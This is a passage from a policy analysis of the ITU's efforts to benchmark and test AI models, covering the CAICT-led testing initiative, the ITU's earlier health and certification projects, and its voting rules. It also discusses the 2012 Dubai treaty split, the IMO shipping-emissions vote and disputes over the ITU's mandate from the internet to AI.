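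The ITU has begun separate work on security. In December 2025 Study Group 17, its cybersecurity committee, notified other standards committees of a planned text on security benchmarks for foundation models (*LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB*, 2025). The recipients included Study Group 21 and committees at ISO/IEC and the European standards body ETSI. The planned text's code suggests that it will be a technical report, which offers guidance and ranks below a Recommendation. Even a good security benchmark might deal only with protecting models from attackers, so whether this work gets closer to the institutes' concerns depends on what the text covers.

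### The Chinese-led testing initiative

The testing initiative launched at the ITU's AI for Good summit in the second week of July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is leading it. CAICT is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The initiative's backers call F.748.44 the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, and describe the testing system they are building from it as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation.

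The launch may have taken place at a workshop on 8 July. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) lists "international initiatives" and the joint development of evaluation systems on the agenda, though the organisers called the event an open, exploratory discussion.

Details of the initiative are scarce. Stokel-Walker names no members apart from CAICT and gives no decision-making rules or test results. In *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026), the ITU's standardisation director picked out his highlights of the summit and mentioned a new group on AI agents but not the initiative. The ITU wrote the standard and provided the venue, but it is unclear how much responsibility it takes for the tests.

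The independence of the tests depends a good deal on who runs them. Somebody has to choose the questions, keep the unpublished ones, settle complaints from companies with poor scores and pay for the computing. If an international committee did all this under published rules, Chinese leadership would be no worse than British or American leadership. If CAICT does it alone, an arm of the Chinese government is grading the products of Chinese companies and their foreign rivals.

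CAICT runs safety assessments of AI in China and invited companies to register for the first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. (The newsletter uses "Safety/Security" because the Chinese word *anquan* means both.) Chinese authorities have also started building a domestic safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) calls this a state-led effort. CAICT therefore probably knows more about running AI tests than anybody on the ITU's staff. But its closeness to the ministry is a problem for its independence, and American companies may hesitate to give it confidential information.

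The initiative may not need anything confidential for product tests. Anyone who can buy access to a model can ask it multiple-choice questions, so the initiative could publish scores for many foreign models without their developers' help.

Stokel-Walker attributes China's prominence to its view that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are out of reach. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17 and works for the American chip company Broadcom, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised. The pattern in Klotz's contribution figures is similar. A testing system would make this prominence matter more, because an unpopular standard can go unused, whereas a published ranking can affect sales and reputations even among people who have never heard of F.748.44.

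### The workshops and the group on AI agents

The ITU has mostly presented its role in testing as bringing people together and agreeing on methods. Introducing its report on the 2025 summit's standards track, ITU (2025) said that standards create "confidence to keep innovating, investing, and doing business internationally". At the 2026 summit, according to Stokel-Walker, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, called international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

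A workshop on 10 July 2026 dealt directly with AI testing. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from the former Soviet region, reports in *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) that the themes were monitoring models so that users notice when performance declines, generating test scripts automatically, and using AI to run tests, from designing the cases to writing the report. The RCC sees the ITU as a place to agree on common rules so that countries can use AI confidently in telecoms and public services.

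The RCC is also setting up a "sandbox" (a controlled setting for trying out technology) for AI benchmarking in Central Asia. Its partners are a telecommunications university in St Petersburg and the AI centre of MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. If other regions follow, the ITU could write methods for regional testing centres without running any of them. This would cost the ITU little, but the centres' results would be only as independent as the institutions behind them.

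The chair of Study Group 11, which works on test specifications, produced a document on the workshop's outcomes, but only people with access to the members' document system can read it (ITU, 2026). The same restriction kept outsiders from reading the face recognition draft. This practice seems unfortunate for an organisation that wants people to trust its methods of testing AI.

The ITU's work on AI agents is closer to the institutes' concerns. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as making purchases or operating other software. On 9 July the ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The group is meant to develop common definitions, ways for agents to identify themselves, and security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. It is also meant to develop frameworks that keep humans in meaningful control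 of tasks such as financial transactions and operating critical infrastructure.

Continuous assessment is a good idea for agents, because a single test before release will miss a problem that appears only after an update or a new connection to other software. But much of the programme is about identity, where the ITU has a strong record with X.509, its standard for digital certificates. A certificate can show which company's agent is asking for a payment, but not whether the agent will behave well once it has the money.

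The group has a somewhat broader base than the CAICT initiative. Stokel-Walker lists Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and electronics company Thales, and the French and Korean governments among the group's backers. Any interested expert can take part. Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi are the co-chairs. The ITU scheduled the first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027. The group reports to Study Group 17, so its proposals would still have to go through the normal ITU process to become standards.

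### The health benchmark that stayed a prototype

The ITU has tried before to get from methods to actual tests of AI. In July 2018 it set up a focus group on AI for health with the World Health Organization. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer who had helped lead work on the H.264 video standard, chaired the group. More than twenty topic groups eventually joined, each working on one medical use, such as detecting tuberculosis in X-rays, identifying snakes after a bite or suggesting possible causes of a patient's symptoms.

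The plan was for doctors to collect and label test cases that developers would never see, so that nobody could train a program on the answers. A developer would submit a program to a shared platform, which would run it on the hidden cases and calculate the scores. In outline, this is very close to what an international evaluator of frontier models would need.

Volunteers built a prototype of the platform from open-source software. The group working on symptom checkers, which included competing companies such as Ada Health of Berlin, started with invented patients and simple programs in place of the companies' products. This let members agree on the data format and scoring before anyone's reputation was at risk. It was a sensible way to begin, but the trial versions went on for years, and the platform appears never to have become a regular service whose results medical regulators relied on.

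Good hidden test cases require patient records, which hospitals may not be free to share across borders, and doctors' time to label them. The volunteers had other jobs, and companies had little to gain from a public test they might do badly on. These problems are not faults in the design. A focus group lacks the permanent staff that a testing service needs, and nobody is required to use its results, as a testing service also needs.

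The group was more successful at producing guidance. By the time it closed in 2023, it had produced documents on regulation, ethics, data and clinical evaluation. That year, the World Health Organization published advice for regulators based on one working group's text. A joint initiative with the World Intellectual Property Organization then took over from the group and presumably produced the frameworks for assessing clinical AI described earlier, which leave the testing to others.

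### The ITU Mark

An older ITU project concerned testing ordinary telecoms equipment. Developing countries had complained that products they bought did not work with other manufacturers' equipment, and that they lacked the laboratories to check. In 2008 the ITU's standardisation assembly adopted Resolution 76, which called for work on testing, help for developing countries and a possible "ITU Mark". Manufacturers would put the mark on products that met ITU standards, so that buyers in countries without laboratories could recognise them.

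The resulting conformity and interoperability programme had four parts: assessing products against standards, holding events where manufacturers test whether their equipment works together, training officials, and helping to set up test centres in poorer regions. The ITU never introduced the mark, because its Council postponed it until the work on assessing products was more mature. In 2022 the title of Resolution 76 still referred to "a possible future ITU Mark programme".

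Opponents, who included manufacturers and several richer countries, had some good arguments. Private and national schemes already tested much of this equipment, so another mark could add expense without adding much information. It could also become a trade barrier if governments required it. Many ITU standards contain options, so two products can each follow the same standard and still fail to work together. A mark of conformity would therefore not have fixed the problem buyers had complained about. The ITU would also have had to decide who was responsible when a marked product failed.

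Some useful parts survived, including the ITU's database of products that meet particular standards, with the testing done elsewhere, and its work with the IEC on recognising suitable laboratories. Study Group 11 leads the ITU's work on conformity testing, and its chair reported on the 2026 workshop about AI benchmarking, so some of the delegates who discuss AI tests will remember the mark.

An ITU mark for AI models would face most of the same objections. F.748.44 leaves testers to assemble datasets, so a model's results could differ between countries depending on how hard the datasets are. Developers can also change a model behind an online service every week, whereas a telephone stays much the same after its test. Any certificate would therefore need an expiry date and probably a requirement to retest after major updates.

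### Good products and dangerous models

Supporters can reasonably argue that the ITU has started in the right place. Most countries have no AI institute. According to Future Ethics, the UN scientific panel's preliminary report found that AI performs less well, and less safely, in many languages with little training data. One example was a system translating into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that confused smallpox with syphilis and antibiotics with insecticide. Such mistakes could kill somebody, and an ordinary accuracy test in Tigrinya would catch them. Frontier developers may never write such a test, but the ITU could plausibly find people among its members who would.

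Some of this work would also apply to more dangerous subjects. Any evaluator has to record which version of a model it tested, under what conditions and with what result. Agreeing on these basics through F.748.77 would make it easier for countries to understand each other's findings, even if each kept its most sensitive questions private.

People can easily mistake a product test for a safety test. A developer with a high score on a UN agency's benchmark would be tempted to advertise it as evidence that the model is safe, and many buyers would believe the claim. The score might be accurate without measuring whether the model gives help with weapons. At the least, a report that follows F.748.44 should plainly list the dangers that the test did not cover.

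Adding those dangers to the standard would be difficult. Both standards took the fast approval route, and the ITU approves product tests quickly partly because no government feels threatened by them. A method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would surely have policy implications, so it would belong on the slow route, where a single state can block it.

The ITU can organise experts and write a serviceable general procedure, but it has little record of running tests. Its health platform remained a prototype, and other bodies do the testing behind the product database. Onoe also reports a new AI for Good Lab, but its stated purpose is to help developing countries connect AI solutions with skills, standards and policy. None of these efforts gives the ITU a team that can draw dangerous abilities out of a frontier model.

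Independence is harder to judge because the CAICT initiative began only in July 2026 and may still gain a broad membership and decent rules. The UK institute also belongs to a government, so state backing alone is no reason to reject CAICT's results. But nobody presents the UK institute as global public infrastructure. If CAICT wants its system to be described that way, testers from other countries will need to repeat its results using questions CAICT did not choose.

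## How countries vote in the ITU, and the treaty split of 2012

The ITU's study groups rarely vote, and product tests for AI have passed through them with little opposition. A plan to test models for dangerous abilities, or to inspect the companies that build them, would probably go to the Plenipotentiary Conference or another conference where every government has a vote. The governments whose companies build frontier models hold very few of those votes. How much this matters depends on what a majority can do, and the clearest case of an ITU majority using its votes is a 2012 treaty conference in Dubai.

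### The voting rules

Each member state has one vote at the ITU's world conferences, in its sector assemblies and in its study groups, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same voting power as India. States lose their vote if they fall behind on their contributions or have not ratified the constitution. Around the time of the Dubai conference, 17 of the 193 members had lost their vote, according to ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?*.

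Under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, a proposal needs the support of one other delegation before a meeting can discuss it. It passes if more than half of the delegations voting for or against it are in favour, and a tie defeats it. Abstentions do not count, so each one lowers the number of votes needed to win. If abstentions exceed half of all the votes cast, the meeting must postpone the matter to a later meeting, where abstentions cannot delay it again. Amending the constitution requires two-thirds of all accredited delegations that have a vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

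Any delegation can try to force a decision by moving to close the debate. One speaker may support the motion and two may oppose it before the meeting votes on it. If the motion passes, the chair must immediately call a vote on the proposal itself. Delegates normally vote by raising their hands, though two delegations can ask for a roll call and five for a secret ballot.

Elections are always by secret ballot. A candidate for Secretary-General needs a majority, and if nobody has one after three rounds, the top two go into a fourth. Each region has a fixed number of seats on the 48-member Council, but states from every region vote on all of them. A European government that wants a seat therefore needs African and Asian votes.

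The ITU seldom uses these rules for anything except elections. It says it takes almost all decisions by consensus, meaning the chair keeps negotiating until no one objects strongly enough to stop the text. Chairs also avoid formal votes by "sounding out the room", an informal check on how much support a proposal has. This is not one of the voting methods in the General Rules, and it caused a good deal of trouble in Dubai.

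### The six regional groups

Governments do much of their bargaining in six regional groups before a conference opens. The Internet Society's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Summary Issues Matrix* (2025) lists the groups as the African Telecommunications Union, CITEL for the Americas, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, the League of Arab States, CEPT for Europe, and the RCC for former Soviet states.

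A government brings its national position to its group's preparatory meetings, where the members negotiate a single text. If enough members support the text and few object, the group submits it to the ITU as a regional common proposal, and a coordinator usually argues for it at the conference. The ITU asks for proposals at least four months before the opening, so positions may be largely settled by the time delegates meet. This arrangement is very useful to small ministries. Governments submitted 1,275 proposals to the Dubai conference, more than a delegation of two or three people could have followed.

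The groups often take different positions on the same text. At the ITU's 2025 development conference, four of them proposed changes to a resolution on IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. The Internet Society found that the agreed version dropped an invitation to governments to monitor the organisations that hand out those addresses. The African and Asia-Pacific groups also wanted to change a resolution on managing radio spectrum, as did Azerbaijan in a proposal of its own. The Arab group wanted no change, but the conference revised the resolution. States can still act alone, and they don't have to vote for their group's common proposals.

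### What governments wanted in Dubai

The World Conference on International Telecommunications, or WCIT-12, met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. This treaty governs how operators in different countries exchange telephone traffic and settle their accounts. States had last negotiated it in Melbourne in 1988, when the public barely used the internet. Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states attended the Dubai conference, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*.

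Russia made the most ambitious proposal about the internet, together with China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and a few others. It would have given states equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of its names and addresses, which the American non-profit ICANN coordinated. The draft leaked at the end of the first week, and its sponsors withdrew it within days.

The Arab and African groups proposed that the treaty promote commercial agreements between telecom companies and online services, because the companies were carrying more and more traffic for services that paid them nothing directly. The United Arab Emirates described this as "reasonable compensation" for the operators, according to ITU's *Finished Transcript, World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 12* (2012). Other states thought such provisions were too detailed for a treaty of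 general principles, or likely to distort the market. The conference moved the subject into a resolution that asked an ITU study group to look into it.

The treaty did include two contested articles, one on network security and one on spam, which the final text calls "unsolicited bulk electronic communications". Both are weakly worded. Under the spam article, for example, states "should endeavour to take necessary measures". Opponents worried that a government could cite this article to justify filtering messages it disliked, since identifying spam usually involves examining a message's content. As a compromise, the conference added a sentence saying that the treaty does not address the content of telecommunications.

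### The sense of the room

Late on 12 December the conference considered a resolution asking the ITU to play an active role in the internet's development. The resolution also repeated a statement from an earlier UN summit that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that the chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room" and delegations raised their name plates. Al-Ghanim saw a large majority in favour and treated the resolution as adopted.

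The next morning New Zealand asked whether there had been a vote. Al-Ghanim replied that there had not, but that the resolution stood. New Zealand asked for the record to show that it had voted against the resolution. The Netherlands said that many delegations had opposed it, so its adoption could hardly count as consensus. Italy later complained that most of the room had stayed silent, according to ITU's *Final Transcript, World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 13* (2012).

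The resolution did not bind states, so it did little legal damage. The procedure was the bigger problem. In a consensus system, opponents can hold up a text by objecting, and in a vote they can demand a proper count or a secret ballot, but here they had neither protection. Al-Ghanim told the plenary that delegations had been abandoning, one by one, a compromise he had worked out with a smaller group.

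### The vote that broke consensus

The formal vote, on the evening of 13 December, was over the preamble. A sentence in the draft committed states to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. African states proposed adding that member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, had an obvious interest in this. Opponents argued that human rights belong to individuals, not states, and that a telecommunications conference should not invent new ones.

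After a long debate, Iran raised a point of order and asked for a vote. The meeting closed the debate by 93 votes to none, with 16 abstentions, and then accepted the African proposal by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The proposal needed 56 votes, a majority of the 110 cast for or against. The vote counts come from *ITUの会議規則* (Tsugawa, 2014), an article on the ITU's rules of procedure by a standards manager at the Japanese operator KDDI.

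Al-Ghanim then announced that the conference had adopted the revised treaty with the added clause. Tsugawa points out that delegates were supposed to be voting only on whether to add the clause. He compares attending an ITU conference without knowing the rules of procedure to playing in Japan's national high-school baseball tournament without knowing the rules of baseball.

Several Western states would not accept the clause, according to EDRi's *WCIT*, an account by a European network of digital rights groups. The United States announced that it could not support a treaty "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance", in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) records that the United Kingdom, Sweden, Canada, Kenya and others then warned that they could not sign either. Egypt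 and Qatar gave the same warning but signed the next day.

The last step was a plenary that opened at 23:30, where Al-Ghanim went through the treaty article by article. Delegates corrected commas and discussed whether "12 calendar months" differed from "12 months", but nobody tried to stop the text, and it passed both required readings in one sitting. The Philippines, Estonia and Australia explained only afterwards why they were not ready to sign, according to ITU's *Finished Transcript, World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 15* (2012).

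The conference therefore never took a formal vote on the treaty as a whole. Thirty-three countries voted against one clause, and a larger number later declined to sign the treaty. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Fiona Alexander, a former US official, and Kevin Farmer incorrectly say that more than 50 countries "voted no" to the treaty changes.

### Two sets of rules

By Ermert's count, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty did so on 14 December. ITU's official list, *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts*, confirms the 89. Some of the other 55, like the Philippines, wanted to consult at home first rather than refusing outright.

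The majority could not bind the other states, because under the ITU constitution a revision of the regulations takes effect only for states that have notified the Secretary-General of their consent. States that did not consent stayed under the 1988 version when the new one took effect in January 2015.

Signing a revision also commits a state to more than signing many other treaties does. A state that signs applies the revision provisionally from the day it takes effect, unless it objected when signing. If it then sends no decision for 36 months, the ITU treats it as having consented. Governments with doubts therefore had a good reason to refuse to sign in Dubai, rather than sign and sort out the details later.

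Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* observed that the conference had in effect created two international frameworks. Asia-Pacific countries were divided, with China, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand signing the new treaty and Australia, India and Japan not signing. Under general treaty law, the 1988 text still governs dealings between a state that accepted the 2012 text and one that did not.

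Telephone calls went through as before after the 2012 split. Operators in much of the world had already replaced the treaty's old accounting system with private contracts, and EDRi doubted that the new text would make much practical difference to the internet. A split would do much more damage to a treaty on inspecting AI developers, at least if the United States and China stayed out.

### Who can reach a majority

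The table assigns each of the ITU's 194 members to one group. Ten African states also belong to the Arab group, but the table counts them under Africa. Azerbaijan and Moldova belong to both the RCC and the European group, and appear under Europe. The last column sorts the 2012 signatories the same way, using today's membership.

| Group | Members | Signed in Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 38 |
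| Europe | 46 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 38 | 16 |
| Americas | 35 | 18 |
| Arab states outside Africa | 11 | 10 |
| Former Soviet states outside the European group | 8 | 4 |
| No group (Israel and Timor-Leste) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 194 | 89 |

If every member votes, a proposal needs 98 votes to pass. No regional group comes close alone, and Africa and Europe are the only two that can reach 98 together, with 100 votes. Africa, the other Arab states and Asia-Pacific together have 103. Europe and the Americas have 81, so a Western proposal backed by every member of both groups would still need 17 more votes.

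Abstaining can change the result. Suppose all 46 European members dislike a proposal but abstain to avoid a quarrel. The number of votes needed to pass it falls from 98 to 75. Africa, the other Arab states and the former Soviet states have 73 votes between them, so they would need two more.

Changing the constitution is harder. An amendment needs 120 votes if 179 delegations attend, as they did at the 2026 Plenipotentiary in Doha, and all are entitled to vote. Sixty delegations can therefore block one, and Europe could reach that number with 14 allies.

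The United States and China, the main builders of frontier models, have two votes between them, about one per cent of the total. Even a generous list that adds the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates has only ten. A conference could therefore instruct the ITU to start evaluating frontier models without the support of any state that has them. (The IAEA leaves many of its decisions to its much smaller Board of Governors.) Such an instruction would bind the ITU's staff but would not oblige OpenAI or DeepSeek to hand over a model.

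A decent argument for this distribution of votes is that most of the people whom AI will affect live in countries that build no frontier models, and few other forums give their governments equal weight. In Dubai, these governments used their votes partly to address ordinary problems. The treaty included provisions on the transparency of roaming charges and on access for people with disabilities, and a resolution promised landlocked countries help getting connected. Hamadoun Touré, then Secretary-General, pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection.

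### How solid the blocs are

Only some of the regional groups were united in 2012. Nearly every Arab state signed the treaty, and Europe was almost as united in not signing. About half the states in the Americas signed, and fewer than half in Asia-Pacific did. In Africa, 38 states signed, but Kenya did not, although the disputed clause was an African proposal. Some of the states that did not sign were absent or had no vote, so the table somewhat overstates the divisions.

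The signatories are also hard to describe as one political camp. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Uruguay, Ghana and Botswana signed alongside Russia and China. Those last two did push for more state control, and CEPA's commentary presents Dubai as a fight against a coalition they led. In *Tipping the Scale* (2014), Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus used the Dubai result and other indicators to identify about thirty "swing states" in the debate over governing the internet. They treat these countries as open to persuasion, which fits the mixed list of signatories better than two fixed blocs would.

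The 2022 election for Secretary-General is stronger evidence against fixed blocs. The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25. Even if the 55 states that did not sign in Dubai and the 49 members not entitled to sign there all voted for her, they would account for only 104 of her votes. At least 35 of the 89 signatories must therefore have voted for her too, and the real number was probably much higher.

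Governments' votes in an election may not reflect their views on policy, though. The ballot was secret, Bogdan-Martin was already a senior ITU official, and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. A government could easily prefer her as a manager and still want the ITU to have more power over the internet. Pham reports that Bogdan-Martin won re-election in 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, but this is weaker evidence because ITU incumbents have often run unopposed.

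The Doha conference also ended with much broader agreement than the one in Dubai, although the shares of states that signed are not directly comparable. Of the 179 states that attended in Doha, 158 (88 per cent) signed the final acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, even though governments had arrived divided over whether to reopen the 2012 treaty. In 2012, 62 per cent of those entitled to sign did so. The Doha acts were a package covering the ITU's general business, which a state can usually sign while recording its reservations, and some of the delegations that did not sign may have left early.

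Alexander and Farmer conclude that the United States needs to spend years building coalitions, because "a vote of one does not win at the ITU". This is good advice for winning an election or changing a resolution, but a powerful state that wants to stop something has other means.

### Pressure from outside: the shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, nearly adopted a global price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Its Net-Zero Framework would have required ships to limit the emissions intensity of their fuel or pay for exceeding the limits. In April the plan won an initial vote by 63 to 16, with the EU, China, India, Brazil and Japan in favour, according to gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year*.

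The United States had walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". It repeated its threats in August. Just before the October session that was meant to adopt the plan, it published a list of possible penalties for countries that supported it, including visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* describes these events.

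At the October session, Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. The motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that Greece and Cyprus, both large shipowning countries, abstained while most of the EU voted to continue. The motion would have failed if nine of the 21 abstainers had voted against it.

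The voting rules helped the opponents, because adopting the plan would have required a two-thirds majority of the treaty parties voting, while delaying it required only a simple majority. The ITU's General Rules also allow a delegation to move to postpone a debate, and that motion takes precedence over any motion to close the debate. A government that wanted to stop an AI proposal at the ITU could therefore ask nervous states to postpone it, which is easier for them than voting it down.

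It is uncertain how many votes the threats changed. The April and October votes were on different questions, and oil producers had their own reasons to resist. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez later mentioned changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Still, a majority of 47 disappeared in six months while the world's largest economy openly threatened the plan's supporters. S&P Global reported that the White House called the delay "a massive win for the American people".

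The year's delay did not produce agreement on the plan. IMO (2025) had announced that the adjourned session would reconvene after twelve months, with states working towards consensus in the meantime, but the session did not reconvene. By the end of the IMO environment committee's regular meeting on 4 December 2026, members had put off adoption a second time, although most countries still backed the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

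They agreed instead to negotiate from a weaker outline. It replaces the two tiers of emissions targets with a single tier, at least at first, and leaves the numbers open. Companies could also comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Tonga warned that the outline only delayed the main disputes until the next session.

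Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. By Gao's account, he argued that winning a vote but damaging unity could complicate the necessary later work, including guidelines, national regulations and arrangements for verification and certification. Supporters of the plan can reply that waiting for unity has so far delayed it by two years and led to the loss of much of its content.

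## How states fight over the ITU's mandate, from the internet to AI

A government that dislikes a proposal at the ITU can try to stop it without winning a vote or making threats, by arguing that the subject lies outside the ITU's mandate, the tasks its members have agreed to give it. States have made this argument about the internet for almost thirty years and now make it about AI too.

### How the ITU gets a new task

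The formal way to change the ITU's mandate is to amend its constitution. Besides the two-thirds vote and the ratifications, an amendment must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the conference opens, which for Doha meant by 9 March 2026. Although they disagree about what the ITU should do, the United States and the African Telecommunication Union both used documents of that date to ask for no change at all to its treaty. The African Telecommunication Union called the stability of the ITU's legal instruments essential.

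A Plenipotentiary resolution is much easier to pass. It takes effect without ratification, as an instruction to the ITU's staff, Council and sectors. In principle, it can only direct them towards purposes already in the constitution. That should be a tight limit, since the constitution defines telecommunication as sending or receiving signals, images, sounds "or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or light. ("Intelligence" here has its old meaning of information.) Running a language model on a server is not telecommunication in this sense, although delivering its answer to a user is.

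In practice, the ITU's mandate has expanded considerably. The Internet Society dates the change to the 1998 Plenipotentiary, after which the ITU extended its work to information and communications technology (ICT) and studied the internet more. Recent resolutions routinely refer to "telecommunications/ICTs", a phrase that can cover almost anything involving a computer. No court routinely checks whether a resolution exceeds the mandate, so the main restraint is possible objections from other members.

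The ITU's staff sometimes start work that the members endorse later. AI for Good began in 2017, five years before a Plenipotentiary first adopted a resolution on AI. At the July 2026 summit, Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that its job is to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and that it cannot make rules. Neither the US nor the Chinese government belongs to the commission. An open letter complained that it also left out civil society and academics.

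### How the ITU lost the internet

In the mid-1990s, the ITU had a real chance of a role in managing the internet's domain names. In 1997 a committee that included the ITU and the Internet Society proposed new domain endings alongside .com, under an agreement that the ITU's Secretary-General would hold and promote. The US government, which had paid for much of the early internet and still controlled its root, the master list of top-level domains, rejected the plan. In 1998 it backed ICANN, a new non-profit company in California, which managed domain names under contract to the US Commerce Department. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, but its board makes the decisions. The engineers of the IETF continued to develop the internet's protocols.

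The ITU's members met in Minneapolis a few weeks after ICANN's founding and adopted two resolutions that they have fought over since. Resolution 101 covers networks that use the internet protocol, and Resolution 102 covers the ITU's role in internet public policy, including domain names and addresses. The resolutions gave the ITU a reason to keep discussing the subject without giving it control of anything.

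The Minneapolis conference also called for a UN summit, which became the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The ITU was the lead organiser, and the summit met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. China, Brazil and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee internet names and addresses. The United States refused, and the Geneva meeting could agree only to ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. The group proposed four models, ranging from a new council of governments to very little change. Shortly before the Tunis meeting, the European Union alarmed the United States by supporting a new arrangement between governments.

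The final text, the Tunis Agenda, left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that anyone can attend but that has no power to make decisions. Both sides could quote the agenda, because it acknowledged that authority over internet-related public policy is the sovereign right of states and also recognised a role for companies and civil society in governing the internet. The sentence about governments' equal role, which caused so much trouble at the ITU's 2012 treaty conference, came from the same text.

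The ITU's later resolutions are similarly mixed. In 2010 members finally agreed to name ICANN and the IETF in Resolution 101, but only in a footnote, under which the ITU was to cooperate with them "on the basis of reciprocity". Under Resolution 102, a Council working group deals with public policy on the internet. Only states can be members, although the group consults others. The Internet Society still opposes any expansion of the group's role.

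### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei brought the ITU a much more technical proposal, with support from Chinese operators and China's industry ministry. Huawei argued that the existing internet protocol would be inadequate for the networks of 2030, which might have to carry holograms, control machines remotely and connect satellites to tiny sensors. Its proposed replacement, New IP, would allow addresses of different lengths, guarantee that urgent data arrived on time, and let each packet of data carry instructions for the equipment handling it. Huawei wanted the ITU's standards sector to plan for this work in its next study period.

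Some of the engineering problems were real. Ordinary internet traffic has no guaranteed arrival time, which is a nuisance in a factory and could be fatal in remote surgery. But the IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet such needs, and said it was already working on several of those needs. A second, incompatible set of protocols would also be expensive for everybody.

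The political objection was that a network with more information about each packet and its sender could also give its operator more power to block them. Huawei denied that it had designed New IP for this purpose. European governments, the United States and others nevertheless opposed the plan, and neither the ITU's study groups nor its 2022 standards assembly adopted it. Similar ideas came back in smaller proposals under other names, which are harder to organise against.

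New IP failed partly because the IETF could argue that it already did this work and that billions of devices used its protocols. Opponents of AI testing at the ITU can similarly point out that national institutes already test frontier models, but their argument is weaker because most countries have no institute and no say in what the existing ones do.

### Governments or multistakeholder bodies

Supporters of a larger role for the ITU argue that governments should have a say in online systems because voters blame their government when fraud spreads online or an attack shuts down a hospital. They add that the engineers who write protocols are not elected. China and Russia make this case most forcefully, and many developing countries agree with at least part of it.

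They also argue that open participation isn't the same as equal participation. Malawi has one vote at the ITU, like the United States. Malawi could in theory send fifty engineers to the IETF, but it would have to find them, pay them and do without them at home. ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions law, although the US government gave up its special oversight role in 2016.

The multistakeholder side replies that the people who build and run networks know most about them. The Internet Society points to the IETF's open process. Network operators adopt IETF protocols voluntarily, so a bad one usually fails. At the Plenipotentiary, by contrast, companies and civil society attend as observers with no vote and limited chances to speak. The multistakeholder side also objects on human rights grounds, since some of the governments that most want authority over the internet censor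 it heavily at home.

The Internet Society isn't neutral, since it is the IETF's institutional home and gets most of its money from the .org domain. But its argument doesn't depend on its motives, and an episode from 2022 supports it fairly well. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying it should stay neutral and keep the internet working. A body of governments might have put the request to a vote. A Russian official could still object that a company in California was in a position to consider the request at all.

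The multistakeholder case is somewhat weaker for AI safety. Voluntary internet standards work because a network that ignores them can't communicate with the others. A company that doesn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons has no such problem, and it may even release the model sooner. A public authority probably has to require the test. The sovereignty case also has a difficulty, because giving 194 governments equal votes does not give them equal power over AI companies that are mostly in two countries.

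### A permanent forum and an unfinished treaty

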